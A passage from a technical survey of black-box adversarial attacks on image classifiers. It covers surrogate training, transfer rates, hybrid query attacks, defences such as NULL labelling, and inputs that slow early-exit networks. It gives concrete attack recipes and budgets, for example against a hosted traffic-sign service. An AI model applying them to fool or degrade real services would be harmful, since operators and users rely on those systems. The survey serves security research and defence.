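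Each round doubles the set, so n starting images become n · 2^r after r rounds. The attacker queries each image once, which makes this the total number of queries as well. For the customer's 800 images:

| Rounds | Images, and queries so far | Days at 1,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 2 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 7 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 13 |
| 5 | 25,600 | 26 |
| 6 | 51,200 | 52 |

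After six rounds the customer would have more labelled images than the company trained on. To slow this growth, the attacker can double the set only for the first σ rounds, then generate new images from κ randomly chosen ones in each later round. The total is then n · 2^σ + κ(r − σ). With σ = 2 and κ = 400, six rounds would take the customer 3,200 + 1,600 = 4,800 queries, or five days. However, the copy is less faithful, with agreement in the digit test falling from 89 to 83 percent.

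Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can make an adversarial example in a single step with the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sgn(∇ₓ c(F, x, y)),

where c is the loss that the surrogate was trained to minimise. Each pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction increases the surrogate's error.

### Results on hosted models

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by three companies. They created the models by uploading MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to each company's automated training service, but they couldn't see the architecture or weights. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.3.

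| Host | Starting images | Queries | Surrogate | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 from the MNIST test set | 9,600 | deep network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 drawn by the researchers | 6,400 | deep network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 from the MNIST test set | 800 | deep network | 87.44% |
| Amazon | 100 from the MNIST test set | 800 | logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 from the MNIST test set | 800 | deep network | 84.50% |
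| Google | 100 from the MNIST test set | 800 | logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Google | 100 from the MNIST test set | 2,000 | logistic regression | 97.72% |

The second row suggests that the starting images need not come from the target's data. The researchers drew those digits on a laptop trackpad, and the result was less than 6 percentage points lower.

These rates include digits that the models would have misread anyway, about 5 percent for MetaMind and 8 percent for the other two. The Amazon model was a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights and is much simpler than a deep network. Papernot and colleagues couldn't find out what Google used, so only the MetaMind results are certain to concern a deep network. None of the tests involved a product that a company had built for its own customers, and reading digits is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition.

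Another of their experiments is closer to the traffic-sign service. They trained the target locally to sort 32 by 32 colour images of German road signs into 43 classes. The attacker started with 500 or 1,000 images and ran six rounds, for a total of 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The target misclassified between 64 and 69 percent of the signs altered with a budget of 0.3. However, the researchers had rescaled the pixel values by their standard deviation, so this budget can't be compared directly with 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack was also untargeted, so a customer who needs the answer "speed limit" should expect a lower rate.

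The surrogate trained from 500 starting images recognised only 60 percent of the signs, while one with the same architecture and 1,000 starting images recognised 71 percent. Adversarial examples from the 500-image surrogate transferred at least as well, so an attacker can't judge a surrogate by its accuracy alone.

The surrogate's architecture had a moderate effect on how often its examples fooled the target. In a test on digits with a budget of 0.4, the rate was 76 percent for a surrogate with the target's own architecture, 61 to 66 percent for other convolutional surrogates, and 43 to 54 percent for surrogates without convolutional layers. A customer who knows only that the service classifies images would probably choose a convolutional network.

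The target's training mattered more. When the researchers trained the target, a digit classifier, on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15, examples made on the surrogate with changes of 0.4 still fooled it 71 percent of the time. Training the target on changes of 0.3 reduced this to 10 percent.

### Data but no queries

*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blind" attacker who never queries the target before the attack. The attacker has a small set of labelled images from the same distribution as the target's training data, and trains a surrogate on these images with their true labels.

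For digits, the attacker had 100 images for training the surrogate and 50 for checking it. For German road signs, the attacker had 150 for training and 100 for checking, which left only three or four training images per class. On digits, the attacker got the label they had chosen on 66 percent of images when they could rewrite 10 percent of the pixels, and on 78 percent when they could rewrite 20 percent. Success rates were generally lower on road signs.

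Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with an average of 55.53 percent from Papernot and colleagues, whose attacker could query the target and altered 28.57 percent of the pixels. That average covers nine surrogate architectures, including the weak ones without convolutional layers, so the comparison does not show that queries are useless. In their own tests, Hosseini and colleagues found that attackers did better with queries than without.

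They also proposed a defence called NULL labelling. The defender adds an extra class, NULL, for inputs that look tampered with, and trains the network as follows:

1. Train briefly on clean images.
2. Measure how much change it takes to fool the network. If changes of a given size are enough to fool it on 60 percent of validation images, the NULL probability for that size is 0.6.
3. Continue training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. For an adversarial image of that size, the network should give NULL a score of 0.6 and split the remaining 0.4 among the real classes, with most of it going to the true one.

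An attack fails if the target returns NULL. The defence reduced transfer to zero on digits. On road signs, it reduced transfer to nearly zero when the attacker changed a few pixels, and to less than 10 percent when the attacker could change every pixel slightly. Accuracy on clean road signs fell only from 97.77 to 97.37 percent. Queries also became less useful for training a surrogate, because the target returned NULL for most of the adversarial ones.

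The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) called the NULL-class defence the most effective to date. That judgement was generous, since Hosseini and colleagues had tested the defence only against examples made on a surrogate. A network with a NULL class still has decision boundaries, and an attacker who can query the network can search along them directly. In the Boundary Attack, for instance, the attacker could treat NULL as a failed step and try another.

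*Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) describes networks that also have a null class but learn it differently, from mixtures of different digits and from digits with shuffled pixels. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine newer defences, two of which return a null label for suspicious inputs, against attackers with surrogate models. Seven of the nine improved accuracy on adversarial examples by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The original NULL method was not among the nine, so these results do not settle how well it works.

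### Twenty images or fewer

A blind attacker still needs labelled examples of every class. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) considers an attacker who has at most 20 images from two classes, cannot query the target, and has neither a pretrained model nor any of the target's training images. The attacker trains a new surrogate for each image to be altered, using that image and a few others.

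An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them. Li, Guo and Chen used autoencoders instead, and their best design uses prototypes. Suppose the attacker has ten photographs of stop signs and ten of speed-limit signs. The attacker picks one photograph of each kind as a prototype, then trains the autoencoder to output the stop-sign prototype for any stop sign and the speed-limit prototype for any speed-limit sign. To do this, the network must learn to tell the two kinds apart. To attack a photograph of a stop sign, the attacker changes it so that the output moves away from the stop-sign prototype relative to the speed-limit prototype.

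The table gives the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers on the resulting images, when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 0.1. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Training images | Accuracy of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.29% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 20 | 57.78% |
| Autoencoder trained to undo rotations | 20 | 45.35% |
| Autoencoder with one pair of prototypes | 20 | 33.94% |
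| Autoencoder with 20 pairs of prototypes | 20 | 31.26% |
| Pretrained classifier | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

Surprisingly, an attack using only 20 images did better than one using a classifier trained on the targets' own 1.2 million. But the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with the pretrained classifier, because Li, Guo and Chen finished their own attack with 100 iterations of a technique for improving transfer and don't appear to have done the same with the pretrained classifier.

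They also attacked a celebrity-recognition service run by Clarifai, using ten face photographs per surrogate. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, the service's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 15.40 percent. A surrogate pretrained on millions of faces lowered it to 14.29 percent, almost the same. With a limit of 0.08, accuracy was 33.67 percent without pretraining and 21.85 percent with it. Better data seem to matter more when the attacker can alter the image less.

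The prototype surrogates were poor classifiers, labeling only 73 percent of new images correctly when guessing between the two classes would give 50 percent. The attack is also less practical because every image needs a new surrogate, trained for up to 15,000 iterations. It is designed to produce any wrong label rather than a chosen one, so it would not reliably make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

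### How success changes with the share of training data

The customer's 800 images are 2 percent of the company's training set. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) measures what an attacker can do with a share of about this size. In federated learning, many participants train one network together while each keeps its own data. The attacker controls some participants, who behave honestly during training, and afterwards uses their data to build a surrogate. The attacker makes no queries and cannot see the final network's weights.

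Li, Gao and Wang divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally among 100 participants. The target was a ResNet-50 and the perturbation budget was 8/255. They took the images that both networks classified correctly and whose altered versions fooled the surrogate, then measured the share of those altered versions that also fooled the target. This share is the transfer rate.

| Share of training data | Images | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate with augmentation and pretraining |
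|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | about 3% | 36% |
| 2% | 1,000 | about 3% | 48% |
| 7% | 3,500 | not stated | about 80% |
| 20% | 10,000 | about 90% | not stated |
| 100% | 50,000 | 72% | not stated |

Augmentation means training on varied copies of the images, and pretraining here means starting from weights learnt on ImageNet. With 2 percent of the training data, the attack nearly always failed without these two techniques and worked about half the time with them. The customer's rate would probably be below 48 percent, because 1,000 images across ten classes is 100 per class, while the customer has about 19 per class. With AutoAttack, a stronger method for making adversarial examples on the surrogate, the transfer rate exceeded 80 percent with 3 percent of the data.

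The fall from 90 to 72 percent in the last two rows is odd, since more data should help. Li, Gao and Wang attribute it to a difference in training: the attacker trained the surrogate in one place, while the target was an average of many participants' networks. In their account, this difference replaced the surrogate's inaccuracy as the main problem once the attacker had plenty of data. When the attacker also imitated federated training, the rate kept rising and reached 99 percent. The size of the effect also depended on the architecture. For a smaller convolutional network, the transfer rate was about 50 percent with 20 percent of the data and 57 percent with all of it.

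The same experiments suggest that the target's own training images are more useful than similar images for building a surrogate for evasion. Surrogates trained on new images from the same distribution did less well, and those trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, were ineffective. However, the target was a federated model, so the result may not hold for a network trained in one place.

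Li, Gao and Wang compared their ordinary surrogate with one trained on images labeled by the target model, which took 500 queries for each participant's data. The queries gave a slight advantage, and imitating federated training without queries gave a larger one.

Other measurements of this kind are scarce, especially from 2025 and 2026. In 2020, Mahmood and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1 to 100 percent, but their attacker could also query the target. The most recent work, *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), analyses how transfer depends on the way data are distributed among participants, not on how much data the attacker holds.

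The choice of images may hardly matter for attackers with strong public models. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses public models to make a single perturbation that can be added to any image to fool CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Replacing ImageNet with another large photo collection as the attacker's data lowered the average success rate only from 69.2 to 65.4 percent, and the rate on German road signs from 89.3 to 82.4 percent. The choice of public models had much more influence. Both collections were large, however, so the comparison doesn't show how an attacker would fare with 800 images.

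### Model extraction and the quality of the copy

Attackers also carry out model extraction by training a surrogate on the target's answers, but they judge success differently. A thief who wants to sell a rival sign recogniser needs accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the true class of new images. Reproducing the company's model requires fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the target, including its mistakes. Suppose the target and the copy each classify 98 of 100 signs correctly but misread different signs. They are equally accurate, but the copy's fidelity is only 96 percent because the two models disagree on four signs.

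An evasion attacker needs neither for its own sake. What matters is whether the surrogate's gradient points in a useful direction for the target. Let g be the gradient of the target's margin loss at an image, and θ the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. If the target is roughly linear near the image, an attacker with its weights and an L2 budget of ε can lower the margin loss by about ε‖g‖. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient instead lowers it by

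ε‖g‖ cos θ.

Li, Gao and Wang use this cosine to measure transfer in a theoretical analysis. The cosine is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for an unrelated model.

The stop sign in the running example has a margin loss of 0.84, and a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74. If ‖g‖ is 1, the white-box attacker can lower the loss by 1.74, so a surrogate succeeds if the cosine between its gradient and the target's is at least 0.48, which means the two are within about 61 degrees of each other. If ‖g‖ is 0.5, the white-box attacker can lower the loss by only 0.87, and the surrogate's gradient must be within about 15 degrees of the target's.

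A poor copy is therefore enough when the attacker has budget to spare, as when the network is undefended and any wrong label will do. A close copy matters more when the budget is small, when the attacker wants a particular label, or when the target was trained to resist attacks. An attacker who recovers the exact weights and architecture no longer depends on transfer.

A surrogate's gradients may be more useful to an attacker than the target's own. Papernot and colleagues found this with defensive distillation, a defence that the Boundary Attack also bypassed. The fast gradient sign method did poorly against the distilled network when it used that network's gradients, but it worked when it used gradients from an undistilled surrogate.

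An exact copy also allows attacks unrelated to evasion. In a 2025 study of how one attack can strengthen another, Liu, Li and colleagues left out model stealing because it turns a black-box model into a white-box one. One attack they included, attribute inference, needs white-box access. The attacker uses a network's internal activity to predict something the network was not trained to report, such as a person's ethnicity from a photograph.

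Liu, Li and colleagues sort combinations of attacks by the stage at which one attack helps another, which can be preparation, execution or evaluation. In their preparation example, the attacker first estimates how common an attribute is in the target's training data, then uses the estimate to build a balanced dataset for attribute inference. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised attribute-inference accuracy from 0.500 to 0.894.

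Adversarial examples can also help an attacker breach confidentiality. In one method, the attacker measures how much noise it takes to change the network's prediction for a given record. This amount tends to differ between training records and other records. Adding the measurement to a standard membership inference attack raised the attack's accuracy from 0.664 to 0.851.

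## Transferring attacks and combining them with queries

An attacker with a surrogate can compute an adversarial example on it and submit the result to the target. This takes one query, or none if the submission is itself the attack. In published tests on ImageNet, the share of such examples that made the target return the wrong label the attacker chose ranges from 0.2 percent to about 85 percent. The share depends partly on how closely the two models' gradients agree and partly on what the models learnt from their training data.

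### Gradients that point the same way

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the cosine rule described in the previous section, under which a transferred attack comes closer to a white-box one as the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's gets smaller.

Suppose the target uses only two features of a photograph, x₁ and x₂. Its margin loss is

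L(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.62,

and it answers "stop" when L is positive. For a stop sign with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, L is 0.08. A white-box attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can lower L by 0.1, which flips the label. The table shows what happens when the attacker follows a surrogate's gradient instead.

| Surrogate's gradient | Angle to the target's gradient | Change to (x₁, x₂) | Target's L afterwards | Target's answer |
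|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 16° | (−0.08, −0.06) | −0.016 | wrong |
| (1, 0) | 53° | (−0.10, 0) | 0.02 | "stop" |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 90° | (−0.08, +0.06) | 0.08 | "stop" |

The attack transfers if the angle is below about 37 degrees (a cosine of 0.8). With a budget of 0.15, the limit rises to about 58 degrees, and the attack from the second surrogate also transfers.

If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every ordinary photograph, all three surrogates can, with suitable thresholds, label every such photograph exactly as the target does. An attacker who compared only these labels would have no reason to prefer the first surrogate.

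Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves each value by the full amount, so the signs of the gradient matter more than its angle. The first surrogate's gradient has the same signs as the target's, so it gives a perfect attack. The third surrogate's gradient has the wrong sign for x₂, and following it would raise L.

Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences on transfer. One is the size of the target's gradient, since a target with a large gradient is easier to fool with any surrogate. The other is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same kind of data. A complex surrogate can have an irregular loss with many small peaks, and an attack that reaches one of these peaks may exploit a weakness that no other model shares.

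They tested this on handwritten eights and nines, using 5,900 images for the target and a different 5,900 for the surrogate, with no queries. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of the model for each learning algorithm. The simpler, smoother surrogates produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on only 20 percent of the surrogate data. However, the attacker has to make larger changes to the images, because smooth models are harder to fool. Most of the models in these experiments were not neural networks, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units, so the result may not fully apply to large image classifiers.

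A finding in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict the gradient explanation. The gradients of surrogates and targets were almost at right angles on digits and on CIFAR-10, as earlier work had found on ImageNet, yet 63.6 percent of the targeted examples for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network transferred.

The two observations are compatible if the budget is large. The L∞ limit of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to 2.77 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the white-box attack in the ZOO comparison needed only 0.18 on average for an untargeted error. By the cosine rule, a cosine of 0.065, or an angle of 86 degrees, would be enough. A targeted error needs a larger cosine, but random errors in the surrogate's gradient may partly cancel over the many steps of an attack. A single measurement of the angle is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack on a deep network will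 transfer.

### Features that both models learnt

The angle between gradients doesn't explain why independently trained models should agree at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the agreement to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

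E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Useful features that fail the second test are non-robust. One example might be a faint texture that appears on most stop signs. People can't see it, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use it. Two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint textures, so an attacker who alters them can fool both.

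To test whether such features exist, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Take an ordinary training image, such as a dog, and pick a new label by a fixed rule that depends only on the old one, such as "cat" for every dog.
2. Use an ordinary network to compute a small change that makes it answer "cat".
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
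4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The new network correctly classified 43.7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10 percent, and 64.4 percent of images from a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original data scored 95.3 and 96.6 percent. The visible dog could only have taught the new network to call dogs cats, so it must have learned its correct answers from the small changes.

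To test the link with transfer, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained five architectures on a dataset of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learnt most from it were the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the explanation that transfer comes from shared features, but five architectures are a small sample. Shared features also don't account for every adversarial example. The paper cites Nakkiran, who constructed examples that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

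Several research groups examined the results in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and largely extended them. Researchers still dispute what the results mean. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature should count as truly useful only if it helps under different ways of training a model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

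The two explanations of transfer overlap, since models that rely on the same features will have similar gradients. A test by Suya, Chi and colleagues supports the role of features. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and one trained on adversarial examples. Such training discourages a network from using non-robust features.

| Surrogates | Transfer to the ordinary target (targeted) | Transfer to the adversarially trained target (untargeted) |
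|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks | 63.6% | 10.1% |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 18.4% | 40.7% |

The goals differ between the columns, so only figures in the same column are comparable. In each column, the surrogates trained like the target did much better than the ordinary ones. The ordinary surrogates were also simpler networks, but using deeper ones made only a slight difference.

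### Ways to raise transfer

Most transfer attacks build on an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. The attacker takes T steps and moves every pixel value by ε/T in each, following the sign of the surrogate's gradient, where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With ε = 16/255 and T = 40, each step is 0.4/255. The usual additions to this method are all meant to stop the attack from exploiting quirks of one surrogate.

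An ensemble is a set of surrogates that the attacker tries to fool at once, usually by adding up their losses. On CIFAR-10, Suya, Chi and colleagues got a targeted transfer rate of at most 53 percent with a single ordinary surrogate and over 63 percent with an ensemble. On digits, the rate rose from 35 to over 60 percent. Adding more models doesn't always help. When they combined all five surrogates from the table above, transfer to the adversarially trained target was only 9.5 percent. They suspect the attack concentrated on the three ordinary networks because these were easier to fool.

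With input augmentation, the attacker computes the gradient on altered copies of the image. These may be shifted or resized, and the Admix method blends in a small part of another image. A change that depends on exact pixel positions does badly on these copies, so the attack favors changes that still work when a network processes the image slightly differently.

Other attackers stabilise the gradient by averaging it over steps or over nearby images. In the momentum method, the attacker keeps a running direction m and updates it at each step:

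mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇c / ‖∇c‖₁,

where ∇c is the surrogate's current gradient and μ sets how much of the old direction to keep. The attacker then moves by the sign of mₜ₊₁. If the gradient for one pixel value keeps changing sign, its contributions cancel, while consistent ones add up.

The attacker can also target the surrogate's internal features, the numbers its middle layers compute, instead of its final scores. For example, the attacker might alter an image of a stop sign to move these features as far as possible from their original values, or close to those of a speed-limit sign. The reasoning is that different networks detect similar shapes and textures in their middle layers, even if they combine them differently at the end.

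### How running time changes the ranking

Papers usually compare these methods after the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues argue in their survey that a real attacker cares about time and has no reason to stop at a fixed number of steps. They ran 11 methods against ImageNet networks, using an ensemble of four surrogates and an L∞ budget of 16/255.

A targeted test on the network DenseNet-201 compared MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with varied inputs, and SMI-FGSM, which uses gradients from different regions of the image. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead. When both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images, MIDI-FGSM did better because it could take about twice as many steps. With enough steps, its success rate rose from below 20 percent to nearly 80 percent, in less time than the Admix attack needed for 40 steps. Comparing the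 attacks only at 40 steps would have missed how well MIDI-FGSM does when it runs for longer.

More attack steps don't always help, and an attacker who can't query the target can't tell when to stop. The altered images fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained target, however, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept increasing. An attacker with a few queries can test versions of the image from several points in the run.

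### Why a chosen label transfers less often

An untargeted attack only has to move the altered image out of the region that the target model labels "stop". A targeted attack must also move it into the region labelled "speed limit", and two networks may have similar boundaries around "stop" but assign different labels beyond them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises an early large-scale test that Liu and colleagues published in 2017. They found untargeted examples that transferred easily, but targeted examples rarely kept their chosen label on another model.

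Suya, Chi and colleagues measured the difficulty on ImageNet. With the best single surrogate, 0.2 percent of their targeted examples transferred, and with an ensemble of three, 3.4 percent did. This is far below the rate of nearly 80 percent for MIDI-FGSM, but several conditions differed:

- The earlier attack used a plain iterated method for 100 steps, without momentum or input augmentation.
- Its budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, compared with 16/255.
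- Its goal was the label that the network considered least likely for each image, which is probably the hardest choice.
- None of its surrogates belonged to the target's DenseNet family, while the later ensemble included DenseNet-121, a smaller relative of the target.

Better methods probably explain much of the improvement. But the last difference also favours the later attack, because it relies on having a model closely related to the target. The customer of the traffic-sign service might not have such a model, because they don't know what network the company uses.

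### Different data and different kinds of output

If transfer depends on shared features, attacks should still transfer when the surrogate and target are trained on different samples of the same kind of image, but less well when they are trained on different kinds. The available results are consistent with this. Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogate and target on separate images of the same digits, and their attacks still transferred. Li, Gao and Wang's CIFAR-100 surrogates were ineffective against a CIFAR-10 target.

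Suya, Suri and colleagues also cite a study in which success fell significantly once the surrogate's and target's training distributions no longer overlapped closely. That study also introduced a modified attack meant to recover some of the loss. According to their survey, attackers whose data partly overlap with the target's do better than those with no overlap. A customer who trained a surrogate on another country's road signs should therefore expect a lower success rate than one with 800 of the company's own images.

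The target's output may also take a different form from the surrogate's. A closed multimodal model, such as a commercial chatbot that accepts photographs, replies in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Suppose an attacker submits 100 stop signs altered to look like speed-limit signs. The model mentions a speed limit in 30 replies, describes some other object in 45, and still describes a stop sign in 25. The success rate is 30 percent if the reply must mention a speed limit and 75 percent if any wrong description counts. A researcher who uses a second model to judge whether each reply is close enough to the intended description may get another figure.

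None of the classifier experiments above tested a closed multimodal model, so their rates can't be used as estimates for one. The closest evidence is the CLIP result in *X-Transfer Attacks*, described earlier, which suggests that attacks can transfer beyond ordinary classifiers. But versions of CLIP are public, so an attacker may have access to a model closely related to the target. Comparing such a result with one on a closed chatbot would require knowing the exact version of each model, the perturbation budget and the rule for counting a reply as a success.

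### Ensemble adversarial training

A defender can use transferred examples too. In adversarial training, the defender adds adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels. If the defender computes these in a single step on the network in training, the training may hide the network's gradient instead of making the network robust, and the network will still misclassify examples from other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, the defender also adds examples computed on several other networks whose weights stay fixed. This trains the network to resist the changes a transfer attacker submits, which are not computed from the network's own gradient.

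An attacker can respond by using methods or surrogates that the defender didn't train against. IncRes-v2ens, one of the ImageNet targets in the running-time experiments, is a published network trained with ensemble adversarial training. SMIMI-FGSM, which adds ordinary momentum to SMI-FGSM, was the strongest attack in most of the other tests, but two methods that correct for the variance of earlier gradients did better on this network. A defender who tested it only with SMIMI-FGSM would have underestimated the risk.

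Training surrogates in the same way as the target also helps the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described above, switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised transfer to the adversarially trained target from 10.1 to 40.7 percent. That target had not gone through ensemble adversarial training, so the figures may differ for a network that had. An attacker who doesn't know how a company trained its model could submit 50 examples from each kind of surrogate. If the model was adversarially trained, at these rates about 20 of the examples from adversarially trained surrogates would succeed, compared with about 5 of the others, and the attacker would know which kind to use from then on.

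A network can also resist transfer attacks but be vulnerable to query attacks. Against the same CIFAR-10 target, the query attack AutoZOOM, a descendant of ZOO that estimates slopes along random directions, succeeded on 64.3 percent of images with at most 4,000 queries each. Its perturbation budget was 0.05, compared with 0.031 for RIBA's 18 percent on another adversarially trained network, and the larger budget probably made a considerable difference.

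### Starting a query attack from a transferred example

An example that fails to transfer may still be close to succeeding. Suya, Chi and colleagues use this in what they call a hybrid attack:

1. Compute an adversarial example for the image on an ensemble of surrogates.
2. Submit it to the target. If it works, the attack has taken one query.
3. If it fails, start a query attack from the failed example instead of the original image. The total change, measured from the original image, must still stay within the budget.
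4. Retrain the surrogates on the images and answers from the query attack, then go on to the next image.

They tested steps 1 to 3 with AutoZOOM and with NES. The attacker sees all scores and has surrogates trained for the same task. The query counts below include queries from failed attacks. In each pair, the first figure is for attacks that start from the original image and the second is for the hybrid.

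| Target | Query attack | Success rate | Average queries per adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | AutoZOOM | 92.9% / 98.2% | 1,203 / 276 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | NES | 98.8% / 99.8% | 1,091 / 340 |
| ImageNet, targeted | AutoZOOM | 95.4% / 98.0% | 44,354 / 30,089 |
| ImageNet, targeted | NES | 100% / 100% | 18,797 / 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, untargeted | AutoZOOM | 64.3% / 65.3% | 2,632 / 2,532 |

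On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most images needed only one query because their adversarial examples transferred immediately. When an example failed to transfer, starting AutoZOOM from it instead of from the original image reduced the average number of queries from 2,143 to 781. On ImageNet, where only 3.4 percent transferred directly, nearly all of the reduction in queries came from these better starting points.

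The hybrid attack hardly helped against the adversarially trained network in the last row, because the surrogates were ordinary networks. With adversarially trained surrogates, it reduced AutoZOOM's queries by 20.5 percent instead of 3.8 percent.

Step 4 had mixed results. On digits, retraining raised the transfer rate from 60.6 to 74.7 percent and reduced AutoZOOM's average from 282 queries to 194. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the transfer rate from 65.6 to 19.7 percent and raised the average from 276 queries to 459. Suya, Chi and colleagues suspect that the images from a query attack are too similar to make good training data, since each group consists of small variations on one photograph. Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates on a target's outputs, but they chose their queries for that purpose. The hybrid attacker gets the additional labels without extra queries, but the query attack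 determines which images are labeled.

Attackers can save more queries if they can choose among many images, such as hundreds of photographs of stop signs, rather than needing one particular image misread. Suya, Chi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against the adversarially trained target. The attacker first submitted the examples that had been easiest to make on the ordinary surrogates, and found ten that transferred after about 20 queries, compared with 101 in random order. After trying every image once, the attacker ranked the failures by how close the target's scores were to a wrong label, and attacked the closest first. Ten more successes took about 1,250 queries, compared with 26,000 in random order.

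### A fair comparison between hybrid attacks

A new query attack that uses surrogates can look better than it is when it is compared with an older attack that doesn't use them. Suya, Suri and colleagues found an example in Tashiro and colleagues' score-based attack, ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose which directions to try on the target. Tashiro and colleagues had compared it with the Square Attack, which uses only the target's outputs. Suya, Suri and colleagues repeated the comparison with four surrogates and added Hybrid-Square, which first submits an adversarial example made on the surrogates and runs the Square Attack only if that fails.

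| Attack | Use of the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | to choose directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | to make the first example | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square, which uses an idea that predates ODS-RGF. Hybrid-Square's average of 117 queries is consistent with 95 percent of the examples transferring on the first query and the rest taking the Square Attack's usual 2,317, though the actual split may have been different. The surrogates were evidently good enough for a simple use of them to beat a sophisticated one. This result depends on surrogates that match the target well. On a target like the ImageNet network with a 3.4 percent transfer rate, the first query would rarely succeed.

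Running time can also change the ranking of query attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues compared two untargeted label-only attacks on the ImageNet network Inception-v3. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of the target's answers, while RayS uses a simple search that takes little computation. BayesOpt succeeded more often when both attacks had the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded more often when both had the same computing time. A customer limited to 1,000 queries a day would probably choose BayesOpt. Someone who has the model in a secure enclave on their own computer, and can query it almost freely, would do better with RayS.

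## Inputs that slow a system down or make it unusable

Transfer and query attacks on images all aim for a wrong label. An attacker who wants to make the sign service unusable for its other customers can submit inputs that take so much computation that everyone else's answers arrive late. The attacker can also cause errors so frequent or disruptive that people stop using the service, even if every answer arrives on time. The first method works only if the amount of computation depends on the input, which is much less true of image classifiers than of language models.

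### Why some inputs cost more than others

An ordinary image classifier resizes every upload to the same dimensions and passes it through the same layers, so every image takes the same number of multiplications, whatever it shows. Attackers look for systems in which some inputs take more computation than others. Engineers designed most of these systems that way so that typical inputs would take less computation.

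Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many networks apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns every negative number into zero. The share of zeros among the numbers that pass between layers is called activation sparsity. An input that leaves more of these numbers positive makes the chip skip fewer multiplications and use more energy. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip individual zeros, so this attack depends on the hardware.

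An early-exit network saves time by stopping partway. Suppose a sign recogniser takes 3 ms to reach a provisional answer and stops there if the top score exceeds 0.90. Otherwise it runs all its layers, which takes 10 ms in total. If it stops early on 80 percent of photographs, the average time per photograph is 4.4 ms. An attacker who submits only images that keep the provisional score below 0.90 makes every request take 10 ms, or 2.3 times the average. The attack can't slow a request beyond 10 ms, because the network has no more layers to run.

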